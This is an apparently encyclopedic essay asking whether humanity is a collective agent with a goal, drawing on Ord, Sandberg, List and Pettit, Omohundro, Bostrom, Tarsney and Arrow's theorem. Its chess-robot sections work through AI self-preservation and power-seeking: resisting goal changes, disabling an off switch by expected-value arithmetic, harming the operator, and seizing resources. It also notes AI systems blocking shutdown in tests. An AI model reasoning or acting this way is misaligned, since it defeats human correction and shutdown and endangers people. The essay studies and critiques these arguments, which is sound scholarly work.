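# Humanity as a Collective Agent: Whether It Has a Goal and Omohundro-Style Drives

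## What it means to call humanity an agent

A group agent is a group that acts on goals of its own, which can differ from those of its members. Philosophers' usual examples are companies, courts and states. Some writers on the long-term future extend the idea to the whole human species. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risks of human extinction and permanent collapse of civilization, the philosopher Toby Ord considers humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time". Sandberg (2025) defends the idea in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, starting from Ord's passage.

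Ord proposes treating humanity as an agent in order to diagnose how its dispositions help or damage its own chances of flourishing, whereas moral philosophers mostly judge what one person does to others. He calls the good dispositions civilizational virtues and the bad ones civilizational vices. The virtues include prudence, patience and self-discipline. He suggests that our treatment of animals and the environment may show a collective lack of compassion and stewardship.

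Ord's practical conclusion depends little on whether humanity is literally an agent. In a 2019 talk on the book, Ord gave five separate moral grounds for protecting humanity from existential catastrophe, meaning any event that permanently destroys its potential. Only one is about virtue, namely that humanity shows too little patience, prudence and wisdom by risking its entire future. The others appeal to the people alive when disaster strikes, the lost future, what we owe past generations, and the chance that intelligent life exists nowhere else. Someone who denies that humanity is an agent can accept all four. In the book, Ord also leaves room for treating civilizational virtues as only a handy way of spotting weaknesses.

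Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, conceded that "humanity is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He answers that the same is true of every collective agent, yet we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This is true, but a company whose directors quarrel still has a procedure for settling what the company will do, and it is hard to name one for humanity.

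### Which humanity?

The answer also depends on what we count as humanity. Ord contrasts the nearly eight billion people alive in 2020 with the whole line of generations, which includes some hundred billion dead, the living, and everyone yet to be born. Sandberg uses a third sense, the worldwide system of people and institutions, which persists as its members change.

Whether humanity is impatient when it burns coal depends on what "humanity" means. Climate aside, burning coal now leaves less for later generations, a worry John Stuart Mill raised in Parliament in 1866. If humanity is everyone now alive, the charge of impatience is weak. The living get the cheap energy and most will die before anyone runs short, so they are no more impatient than a pensioner who spends her savings. If humanity is everyone who ever lives, the same conduct looks impatient, because it uses up early in humanity's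 life what would be needed later. If humanity is the worldwide system, it can be patient or impatient only if some part of it weighs later use against present use. Sandberg makes the underlying point that a person's patience is relative to a human lifespan, and that patience on the scale of a civilization may leave living people worse off.

Whether humanity is an agent at all also depends partly on which sense of "humanity" we use. Ord observes in his talk that we could not make even a crude iron shovel if each generation had to learn everything anew, and he describes this passing on of knowledge as cooperation across time. The cooperation runs in only one direction, because the dead cannot adjust to what their successors do and the unborn cannot act yet. A person's life is similar in that only today's self can act today, and we still regard the whole life as that of one agent. But memory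 and intention link a person's days, and the nearest things humanity has to them are its records, laws and institutions. The comparison therefore favours the worldwide system as the candidate for agency, even though Ord's phrase refers to all the generations.

### Two accounts of agency

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett tested for agency by prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards a thing is to treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do what makes sense given them. A thing is an agent if this makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable", a criterion List quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. A volcano is not an agent by this test, because physics predicts it better. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use a similar test and accept that it sets no sharp threshold for agency. As engineers turn a simple mechanism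 into an increasingly clever robot, it becomes more efficient to describe it by its goals than by its mechanics, but there is no particular moment when it becomes an agent.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit characterize an agent by how it works. It must have representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its surroundings to pursue its motivations in light of its representations. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), *Group Agency* offers these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. List later wrote, slightly more cautiously, that an agent meets "at least" these three. He also disagrees with Dennett, who holds that being an agent consists in being successfully interpretable as one. List treats successful interpretation as only good evidence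 that something meets the conditions.

A person passes both tests easily. List, for example, believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. A driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crossing does well to infer that she means to cross. As Korinek and Balwit point out, calculating her path from the movements of her legs would work badly.

A thermostat is a harder case. Its metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, its dial sets a target, and its switch turns on the heating when the room is too cold. On a generous reading, these are a representation, a motivation and an action, so the thermostat meets List and Pettit's conditions. It does worse on Dennett's test. Supposing that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees gives us a prediction that is perhaps useful but hardly voluminous, since it covers a single switch and we could make the same prediction from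 a wiring diagram. List and Pettit's own model of a simple agent, a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table, is more flexible because it can handle bottles of any size, wherever they lie. Philosophers still dispute where the lower limit of agency falls. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that they start from human intentional action and then find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. If the standard is low enough to include a thermostat, humanity may well meet it, but we would learn very little from calling humanity an agent.

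A crowd is not a collective agent. List's example is the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. Each is an agent, but attributing a belief or a goal to all of them together explains nothing further. He says the same even about some groups that cooperate. When workers strike, or villagers join to provide something they all need, they may share an intention and bring about a result none could manage alone, but the individuals are still the only agents. Ord cites the eradication of smallpox as a project too great for any one country. This joint achievement does not alone settle whether a further agent called humanity acted, or whether many governments and health workers cooperated somewhat as the villagers do.

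List argues that we have a provisional reason to believe that firms and states are agents. Economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, with the same models of rational choice that they apply to persons, and he holds that they cannot make sense of the behaviour otherwise. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists have the same sort of reason for believing in electromagnetic fields. This argument helps Ord, whose main worry was disagreement, because it allows a group with internal disagreements to be an agent as long as we still need to ascribe agency to it to explain what it does overall.

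But the argument supports agency only where the explanation needs it, and the largest agents in List's examples are states. A theorist who models the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union treats the two states as players and does not add a third player made up of both. A defender of humanity's agency would have to identify conduct that we cannot explain well by looking at states, firms and persons. Writing about AI systems, Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that a realist account of agency, like List's, should also require some unity of purpose. A firm can plausibly meet that requirement, but it is in doubt whether humanity can.

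### Intelligence and consciousness are different matters

Intelligence here means skill at solving problems, and humanity clearly has a great deal of it, since any one person knows how to do only a small fraction of what the species can do. But being intelligent does not make something an agent. Traders in a market may jointly solve the problem of getting bread to a city without anyone, or the market itself, having the goal of feeding the city. Conversely, the robot that rights bottles is an agent with very little intelligence. Intelligence is also a poor basis for the argument because the term is not neutral. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that any definition of it contains a judgement about which behaviour is desirable, so calling humanity intelligent would partly reflect what the speaker admires.

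The conditions for agency also do not require felt experience. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, and minds are entirely physical, the United States is probably conscious, because it has the kinds of complex organisation that materialists think produce consciousness in animals. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that states can be agents but tentatively argues that they feel nothing, based on integrated information theory, a theory of what makes a physical system conscious.

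### Sandberg's case for a civilization that acts

Anders Sandberg, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, asks whether a civilization can have virtues. A virtue in the full sense requires good conduct for the right reasons, so a civilization can have virtues only if something in it reasons and chooses.

Sandberg defines a civilization as a cohesive, long-lasting social structure with a "high degree of coordination across time and space" that changes its environment in an organised way, for systematic reasons that persist. It may replace its institutions, as Egypt did dynasty by dynasty, provided that it stays coherent enough to keep acting on its surroundings. Because the definition includes coordination and reasons, anything that satisfies it already has most of what makes something an agent. Whether humanity satisfies it remains open. Sandberg admits that it is debatable whether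 the world has enough coordination today, and falls back on the claim that a global civilization may come into existence later if it does not exist now.

His best example of such a civilization at work is the growth of environmental concern. Scientists noticed dangers, activists and intellectuals publicized them, and national and international organisations deliberated and responded with laws, treaties and money. This process can easily be read as meeting List and Pettit's conditions, since something represents the problem, something is motivated and something acts, but it can be read about as easily as many separate agents reacting to one another.

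Sandberg then addresses two opposing objections. The first is that history follows laws that nobody chooses. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade held that individuals are free agents but the species is a product of necessity. The modern version relies on what physicists call *scale separation*. We can describe the pressure and temperature of a gas without knowing how its molecules collide, and perhaps economic growth and public opinion are similarly independent of what particular people decide. If so, humanity's conduct just happens, and praising or blaming it makes no sense.

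Sandberg answers with Karl Popper's argument that ideas change the course of history and that we cannot predict an idea before somebody has it. In physical terms, scale separation fails, as when one crystal grain slips under strain and sets off an earthquake. At Bretton Woods in 1944, particular people with particular ideas, helped by a fair amount of accident, set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. Small groups seem to have started many other institutions that shape the world, including religions and the World Wide Web.

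This refutes at least the claim that fixed laws govern everything. It is weaker evidence that humanity is an agent, since an earthquake is also unpredictable but makes no choices. The Bretton Woods story shows that a few delegates could change the world, which is evidence of their own agency. To show that humanity is an agent, Sandberg needs to show that the effects of such meetings add up to something that reasons.

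The opposite objection is that if small causes can always swell into large ones, perhaps history is an unpredictable sum of individual acts, with too little regularity for the whole to have reasons for anything. Sandberg replies that people are good at building institutions that reduce uncertainty, process information and coordinate action. He points to the Catholic Church in medieval and early modern Europe, which could produce integrated action on the scale of a civilization. This counters the claim that there is no structure at all, and makes it credible that very large bodies can act. But the Church was one organisation with a recognised head, in one part of the world, and it had rivals even there, so the example does not show that all such bodies together act as one.

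He thinks it makes sense to say that humanity has a character and shows some collective agency. Autonomy is a stronger property, because an autonomous agent controls its actions through rational reflection. Humanity has little of that control, since it is divided among states with no authority above them. He sees the beginnings of autonomy in the International Court of Justice, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He suggests that humanity "may be slowly gaining autonomy as a group agent", possibly with AI helping to coordinate. It would not need a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-maker, to be autonomous, just as a person can be autonomous despite having conflicting impulses.

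On the Aristotelian view of virtue, a thing can only be excellent relative to a *telos*, an end that it exists to fulfil. Sandberg does not settle what the telos of a global civilization is, and no amount of coordination would settle it. He says it might be the summed well-being of everyone in the civilization, or something more like choosing its own trajectory. Pursuing one could lead to a very different future from pursuing the other.

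### Three questions

The same three questions apply to a robot, a committee, a beehive or the species, and a candidate can do well on one and badly on another. One of them is whether the whole acts as a unit. The striking workers show that cooperation is not enough for this. The group must do something that we cannot explain as well by listing what its members do.

To have one coherent goal, humanity would need to rank outcomes without cycles or contradictions, and the ranking would have to be stable enough to guide a series of choices. This standard must allow for degrees, because individual people would fail a strict version. Korinek and Balwit note that people have several values whose influence changes over time, and may behave in ways that fit no consistent ranking. Still, a person usually keeps a goal long enough to carry out a simple task.

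Another question is whether humanity does what it does *because* that serves the goal. Sandberg's discussion of markets shows why this is a separate question. Self-interested traders may bring about general prosperity, but as a by-product of their bargains, not because the market desires it. The same distinction applies to self-preservation, which Ord and Sandberg count as a civilizational virtue and which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted as a drive in almost any artificial agent with a goal. Humanity has survived so far, but eight billion people, each looking after themselves and their families, could produce the same record without humanity wanting anything.

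## The chess robot: how a goal gives rise to drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is self-protection, which he predicted would arise even if nobody built a will to live into the machine. The argument seems to require only a goal and some skill at choosing means to it. If so, it should also apply to a group that has a goal, and to humanity if humanity has one.

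Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. This function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot is also rational in the economist's sense, which means it chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Survival, money and people are not part of the goal.

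### From the goal to the drives

Suppose the robot can rewrite its own software. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) points out that such a change affects the robot's whole future. If it finds a better search algorithm or a way to learn faster, it plays better chess from then on. So it has a strong reason to improve itself, and to study its own design first. Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification would help much, because a system that gains from modifying itself will treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If we forbid the robot to change its own code, it might build a second program that does the forbidden work.

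Rewriting itself is also dangerous for the robot, since a careless change could alter its goal. Omohundro thinks this gives the robot a reason to make its goal explicit. Its designers may have left the goal implicit in the code, and later changes are unlikely to preserve a goal that nobody has written down. A robot that values both chess and checkers has a further reason, because it has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

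Omohundro also expects the robot to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and petrol without ever being better off by her own standards. Other agents can exploit her by offering a series of trades that she accepts one at a time but that together leave her poorer. A theorem from economics shows that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised some expected utility is open to losses of this kind. Omohundro concludes that a self-improving system will look for these weaknesses in itself and remove them, including ones that no rival has exploited yet.

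The robot will then protect its goal. If a roboticist tries to make it play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. The altered robot would be content, but the robot compares possible futures by the goal it has now. Omohundro allows for some odd exceptions. A very poor system might delete parts of its utility function to save storage space, or accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. A threatened system might adopt a taste for revenge and show it to its enemies as a deterrent.

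The argument for self-protection is the shortest, and Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a robot that wants to play chess has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to harden its body, keep copies of its data in several places and guard against intruders. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

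The robot has a reason to acquire resources, because chess takes computing power and money buys chess books and tutors. If it has no other concerns, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

The same logic gives the robot a reason to use what it already owns efficiently. An improvement takes resources once but benefits the robot for the rest of its existence. Omohundro adds that the robot should divide resources among its parts so that an extra unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. If an extra hour of computing would help the robot more in endgames than in openings, it should shift hours to endgames until the gains are equal.

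### A worked example

Omohundro gives no figures, so the ones in this example are made up. Suppose the robot would play 10 games a day for 100 days and, for simplicity, that its only goal is to play as many games as possible. There is a 40% chance that the roboticist will unplug it for good at the end of day 50. It will play 500 games if he does and 1,000 if he doesn't, so the expected number is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800 games.

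The robot could disable the switch. This would take two days, so it would miss 20 games, but nobody could unplug it afterwards and it would play 980. Since 980 is more than 800, it disables the switch. In general, it will do so whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that someone unplugs it, *L* is the number of games it would then miss, and *c* is the number it misses while disabling the switch. Here *L* is 500 and *c* is 20, so even a 5% chance of being unplugged would be enough.

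We can treat the other drives the same way. Suppose the roboticist plans to make the robot divide its games equally between chess and checkers from day 51. The robot would then play 750 games of chess instead of 1,000 (setting the unplugging aside), so by its present goal it would give up as many as 249 games to prevent the change. Or suppose that two days of reprogramming would let it play 11 games a day instead of 10. On day 1, reprogramming would raise its total from 1,000 games to 1,078, since it would play for 98 days at the new speed. With only ten days left, reprogramming would leave eight days for play and reduce the remaining games from 100 to 88.

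A second robot wants to play 500 games within the 100 days and places no value on further games. If left alone, it reaches 500 at the end of day 50, just before the roboticist might unplug it. Disabling the switch would gain it nothing and take two days' work. This robot therefore has no reason to protect itself, even though it is as clever as the first and faces the same switch and the same roboticist.

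The result depends on the dates. If the roboticist might come on day 40, the robot could lose 100 games it wants, so it again has a reason to disable the switch. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later generalised Omohundro's argument, raises a subtler problem in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones. If it has nothing better to do, it could go on checking them forever and keep acquiring resources for more checks. The 500-game robot could likewise want to stay on to recount its games. So a modest goal removes the drive only if the robot at some point treats the goal as achieved, or if further checking gets in the way of something else it cares about.

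### What the argument needs

The derivations rely on four conditions. The agent has one stable goal, it compares plans by how well they serve that goal, more time and resources help it achieve the goal, and nothing easily counteracts the resulting drives.

The robot had one stable goal because its designers gave it one. Omohundro also thinks that systems without a coherent goal will acquire one, since incoherent preferences waste their resources, but this part of the argument is weaker. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem shows only that an agent which isn't an expected utility maximiser can be exploited, not that it will be driven to become one. Bostrom makes a similar point about probabilities. Someone with incoherent beliefs will lose money to a clever enough bookmaker, but she may lose very little if she never meets one or never bets, and she avoids the work of sorting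 out her beliefs.

Groups make the difficulty worse. In his 2008 talk Omohundro said that irrationality in the whole often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. Dai (2008) argues in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AI systems may be unable to agree to merge into one rational system, though they could agree to merge into an irrational one. Suppose one partner wants to spend everything on chess, the other wants to spend everything on checkers, and the only compromise both accept is to toss a coin. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers the toss to both outcomes, because the toss is worth the average of the two and an average can't exceed both. The merged system does prefer the toss, because it is fair. A group may therefore lack the robot's kind of coherence because its members have bargained sensibly.

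The need for a chooser rules out most chess programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that the goal of a chess program has no meaning outside the space of moves that the program searches. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. Such a program compares only moves on a board, so it cannot prefer a future in which it stays plugged in. Omohundro's robot differs because it represents its own switch and the man walking towards it. The objection therefore doesn't refute his conclusion about the robot, but it shows how much he assumes about the robot. Groups may have the same limitation as chess programs. A committee may decide competently about the matters on its agenda but have no procedure for considering whether the group itself will still exist in fifty years.

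The 500-game robot shows why the goal must be one that more time and resources help achieve. Many human wants are largely like this robot's. A person who has just had lunch, for example, doesn't usually want another. People do accumulate far more than they need, but Bostrom attributes much of this to social motives such as status, friends and influence. These motives depend on having other people to impress, which humanity as a whole doesn't have.

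Counter-pressure can come from inside or outside the robot. Its goal may contain other terms, so that it wants to play chess and also wants people to stay alive. Or other agents may ensure that the robot loses more from the conduct than it gains. Omohundro compares his robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and notes that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. In the worked example, a penalty of 200 games for touching the switch would have been enough. If somebody can cancel a drive with a small penalty, or with one extra line in the goal, the drive is little help in predicting how a system will behave.

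### "Guided by simplistic goals"

In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a later chapter, Omohundro writes that the same drives also appear in rational animals, in humans, and in "corporations, and political groups guided by simplistic goals". The claim is limited to political groups with simplistic goals, and perhaps corporations with such goals too, so it does not mean that every large organisation will protect itself and gather resources as the robot does.

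"Guided" means that the goal steers what the group does. A party may print a goal in its manifesto while quarrels between factions determine how it acts, in which case we can infer nothing from the printed goal. "Simplistic" means that the goal contains little that would restrain the drives. Omohundro contrasts the robot with most humans, who are compassionate, weigh narrow aims against broader ones, and live in societies that punish antisocial behaviour. How far corporations fit his description depends on what is written into their purposes and who enforces them.

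Humanity fits it badly, because nobody has identified a goal that guides humanity, and a goal built from what people care about would be far from simple. In one respect, though, humanity is closer to the robot than any company is. Courts and competitors surround a company, but there is no society of other species to punish humanity, so any restraint has to come from its own members or from the limits of nature.

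### Bostrom's restatement

Bostrom turned Omohundro's argument into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

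He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes overcome. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. This distinction is useful for thinking about groups, since a group might reason its way to self-protection without having anything like an urge.

Bostrom also treats keeping one's goals as more basic than survival. He thinks survival seems more basic among humans because we value it for its own sake. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to continue, as long as something continues with the same goal. Likewise, if humanity has a goal, its self-preservation drive is to keep something in existence that will pursue that goal. This need not be the present system of states and institutions, or even the present species. Expecting humanity to protect itself *as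 it is now* requires the further premise that humanity values its present form or that nothing else would serve the goal as well.

Bostrom is also more careful than Omohundro about resources. A superintelligent agent with mature technology and no serious rivals would have reason to keep acquiring them almost without limit, even if it cared only about one small volume of space, because it could use the surplus to guard that volume. But the effort may not be worth it for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or for one that faces others of similar power. The thesis is therefore strongest for a singleton. A unified humanity would resemble one, since it would have no equals on Earth. Humanity as it stands consists of agents of similar power watching one another, and Bostrom says we don't fully understand the instrumental reasons that apply in that situation.

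### A formal model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to support a previously philosophical argument with mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent places a value on the final state of each region, and they assume it always follows a plan that maximizes the total.

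They focus mainly on regions to which the agent is *indifferent*, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its total. The agent acts in such a region only to gain resources to use elsewhere. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it borrows and yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later generate more than that.

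Their weakest theorem is that if a cheap lunch in such a region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then some best plan includes resource-producing actions there. This shows only that we can't easily rule out the agent's interference. A stronger theorem assumes that the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and concludes that *every* best plan includes such actions. This conclusion still holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided the most it could lose there is less than what it gains elsewhere.

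Their illustration is a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1 until the agent burns it. Burning a bit destroys it and releases enough energy to flip one other bit. The world has two regions of four bits each. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the home region, which starts as four 0s, and is indifferent to the other region. It can score 2 using only the home region, by burning two bits to flip the other two. It can score 4 by burning all four bits in the other region and flipping every bit at home, so it does that. Even if it cared a little about the other region, with at most 1 point depending on it, it would still interfere there, because doing so gains 2 points at home.

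Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expected intelligent machines to cooperate with us or leave us alone. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than force or other means would. Even when resources are abundant elsewhere, the agent still gains by stripping a region if doing so yields more resources than it uses up.

The theorems are sound, and the paper describes them as not difficult. They concern an agent that already maximises a fixed utility function and can always find the best plan, so they don't show when a real system with limited abilities would start behaving this way. The model treats self-preservation crudely, because the agent is outside the world it acts on and can't be damaged like the objects in it. The main gap in applying the model to humanity is that it assumes a fixed utility function from the start. A civilization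 that clears forests it doesn't care about looks like the agent in the bit world, but a few million farmers who each wanted a field would look the same even if they shared no goal.

### Biases, guarantees and power

Other philosophers have questioned whether the thesis holds even for ideally rational agents. Tarsney (2025) discusses two of them in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Gallow argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent, but he doesn't count the pursuit of power among them, and he thinks instrumental reasoning yields biases rather than guarantees. Thorstad, also in 2024, argued that theorems about power-seeking from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, don't show what they are supposed to show. As Tarsney says, both arguments are mainly negative. They find too little support for the claim about power but don't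 show that it is false.

A bias towards keeping options open does not guarantee that every agent will do so. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The wide door leaves two of three possible outcomes open, and the narrow door leads only to the third. If the agent's favourite outcome is chosen at random, it will take the wide door two times in three. This bias results from instrumental reasoning alone. But an agent whose favourite lies behind the narrow door has no tendency to take the wide one, not even a weak tendency that something else overcomes.

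Tarsney tries to identify what is right in the thesis. He represents an agent's situation as a branching tree of choices and chance events, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Because we don't know the agent's final goals, he draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance. An instrumental goal is then convergent, roughly, if it is rational to pursue under most final goals. Under several definitions of power, he finds that it is a convergent instrumental goal, to different degrees. His framework is more general than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, because it needs no special rules about regions and resources.

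He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. For example, suppose we offer our robot either a large sum of money or a much faster processor. Each lets it do things the other doesn't, and without knowing whether it wants to hire grandmasters or search more moves, we can't say which makes it more powerful. In such cases, convergence doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that can have any outcome it likes doesn't need to trade one kind of power for another.

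Tarsney's results are about agents that maximise expected utility, and they concern only power that the agent can direct. Humanity has more power over the Earth than any other candidate for agency, so the prediction would seem to be strongest for humanity if it meets these conditions. But if no one can direct humanity's power towards an end, we can't predict what humanity will do from how much power it has.

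### Evidence from AI systems

The analogy between machines and groups depends on the claim about machines. An AI system blocking its own shutdown in a test is, by itself, weak evidence for an Omohundro-style drive. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots trying to stay alive, so it may be imitating them. It may also have learned in training to get around anything that interrupts a task. The chess example suggests a better test, in which the off switch stays the same and the goal changes. If the system resists when shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but not when the work is already done, as with the 500-game robot, its resistance probably serves the goal. Tarsney notes that today's language models aren't very agentic on their own but can behave like agents inside a larger system that carries out their plans, so results about the bare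 model may not hold for the system, or vice versa.

### Four ways a group can look driven

Suppose a town's chess club has lasted for eighty years and built up a large cash reserve. It looks like Omohundro's robot because it has protected itself and acquired resources. At least four things could explain this.

The club exists to promote chess in the town, and it may have set money aside because its committee concluded that there would be less chess if the club closed. In that case, the group's goal explains its conduct, and we are seeing an Omohundro-style drive.

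A selection effect could produce the same record. Perhaps the town once had a dozen clubs. Some happened to keep reserves, and those without reserves closed in the first bad year. The surviving club looks prudent although nobody in it thought about survival. Omohundro himself appeals to a process like this when he says that natural selection and economic competition remove irrational behaviour from animals and firms. But selection can produce such a pattern without the survivor having reasoned its way to it.

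Or the members may keep the club open for reasons of their own. The treasurer likes being treasurer, and a dozen pensioners like having somewhere warm to go on Thursdays. They would keep it open even if it switched from chess to bridge.

Finally, the parts of the club may be competing. Its junior and senior sections each hoard money so that the other won't get it, and the reserve grows larger than anyone thinks the club needs. Each section may well be reasoning like the robot, but the club as a whole isn't, and its members might even play more chess if both sections spent their money.

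Only the first explanation gives the club an Omohundro-style drive, although the club's accounts and minutes might look similar in all four cases. We can sometimes tell the explanations apart by finding a situation in which survival no longer serves the goal. Suppose a better club opens next door and offers to take over all the members and money, so that the town would certainly have more chess if the old club closed. A club that preserves itself for the sake of chess will accept, but one whose members come for the company or whose sections are guarding their budgets will probably refuse.

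This test is harder to apply to humanity, because nobody can offer to take over from it. Selection also has to work differently, since there has only ever been one humanity and careless ones can't have been eliminated. It can act on humanity's parts, such as states, firms and customs, which may have become good at lasting and growing without humanity having any such aim. Humanity's survival so far is also poor evidence that it has been trying to survive, because we wouldn't be here to discuss it if humanity had died out.

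## Groups that vote: when many preferences make one agent

The chess robot got its goal from its designers, but a group usually has to get its goals from its members, and the simplest way is to let them vote. If every member ranks the options consistently, the group's ranking is often consistent too. But voting can also produce an inconsistent group ranking, and better voting methods don't fully solve this problem.

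### A committee that pays to go nowhere

Suppose the town chess club's committee has to decide where the club will meet. Its three members rank the rooms as follows, best first:

- Ann: library, pub, hall
- Ben: pub, hall, library
- Cara: hall, library, pub

If they vote on two rooms at a time, the library beats the pub (Ann and Cara prefer it), the pub beats the hall (Ann and Ben), and the hall beats the library (Ben and Cara). Whichever room the club has, a majority would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that the majority's preferences have no maximum, even though each voter's do.

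Anyone who controls the rooms can make money out of this. Suppose the club meets in the hall, and a letting agent offers to move it to the pub for £10. Ann and Ben vote for the move. He then offers the library for another £10, and Ann and Cara accept. For a third £10 he offers the hall, and Ben and Cara accept. The club is now back in the hall and £30 poorer, which all three members think is worse than having stayed there. Each of them voted for two of the three moves, both times to get a room they liked better.

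The trick works only if the members consider each offer on its own and think each better room is worth the fee. A real committee would notice the pattern, probably within the first round of offers, and might refuse to reopen a question once it has voted. That would save the money, but the order of the votes would then decide the result, because the room left until last wins. For example, if the committee votes on the library and the pub first and then puts the winner against the hall, it chooses the hall. The chair can therefore pick the room by setting the agenda, so we learn little about what the committee wants from the room it chooses.

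Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find such cycles in its own preferences and remove them. A single agent can do this easily, because nobody else has a stake in the preferences it revises. But the committee can remove its cycle only by ranking some pair of rooms against the wishes of two of its three members.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any procedure could do better. He considered procedures that take in every member's ranking and return a ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

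- The procedure works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

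Voting on pairs fails because it can return a cycle. The Borda count, which dates from 1781, avoids cycles by giving up the last condition. With three options, each member gives two points to her favourite and one to her second choice. The committee's three rooms tie at three points each. Now suppose Ann and Cara rank the pub first and Ben ranks it last, but nobody changes their mind about the hall and the library. The hall still has three points, but the library now has two. The group now prefers the hall to the library only because its members changed their minds about the pub. This would be an odd feature in a goal that is supposed to guide a long series of choices, though it isn't exactly irrational.

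Another way out is to let the group be indecisive. Allan Gibbard showed that if we require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, and keep Arrow's other conditions, we always get an oligarchy. The oligarchs get their way when they all agree, and any one of them can block a group preference that goes against her own. We could avoid favouritism by making everyone an oligarch, but then the group would prefer one thing to another only if nobody objected, so a humanity of eight billion people would have very few preferences.

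A particular group can have a coherent ranking despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem is about procedures that must handle every possible combination of rankings, whereas a given group has only one. If Ben swapped the hall and the library in his ranking, the majority would put the library first, the pub second and the hall third, with no cycle. So when some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that the will of the people is an incoherent idea, they go too far if they mean any particular group. We can't deduce from the theorem that humanity has no coherent ranking, but we also can't assume that it has one just because each person does. Nobody has held the vote of eight billion people that would settle the matter.

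### Majorities that contradict themselves

An agent needs beliefs as well as preferences, and voting on beliefs causes a similar problem. Suppose three members of a panel agree that we should cut emissions if, and only if, warming is dangerous and cuts are affordable. They vote like this:

| | Warming is dangerous | Cuts are affordable | We should cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | yes | yes | yes |
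| Emil | yes | no | no |
| Farah | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the panel as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) generalises it to any group that has to decide connected questions. In one of the paper's cases, workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. A majority accepts each of three premises, but every worker rejects a different one. If the company reasons from the premises the majority accepts, it will make a sacrifice that every worker opposes.

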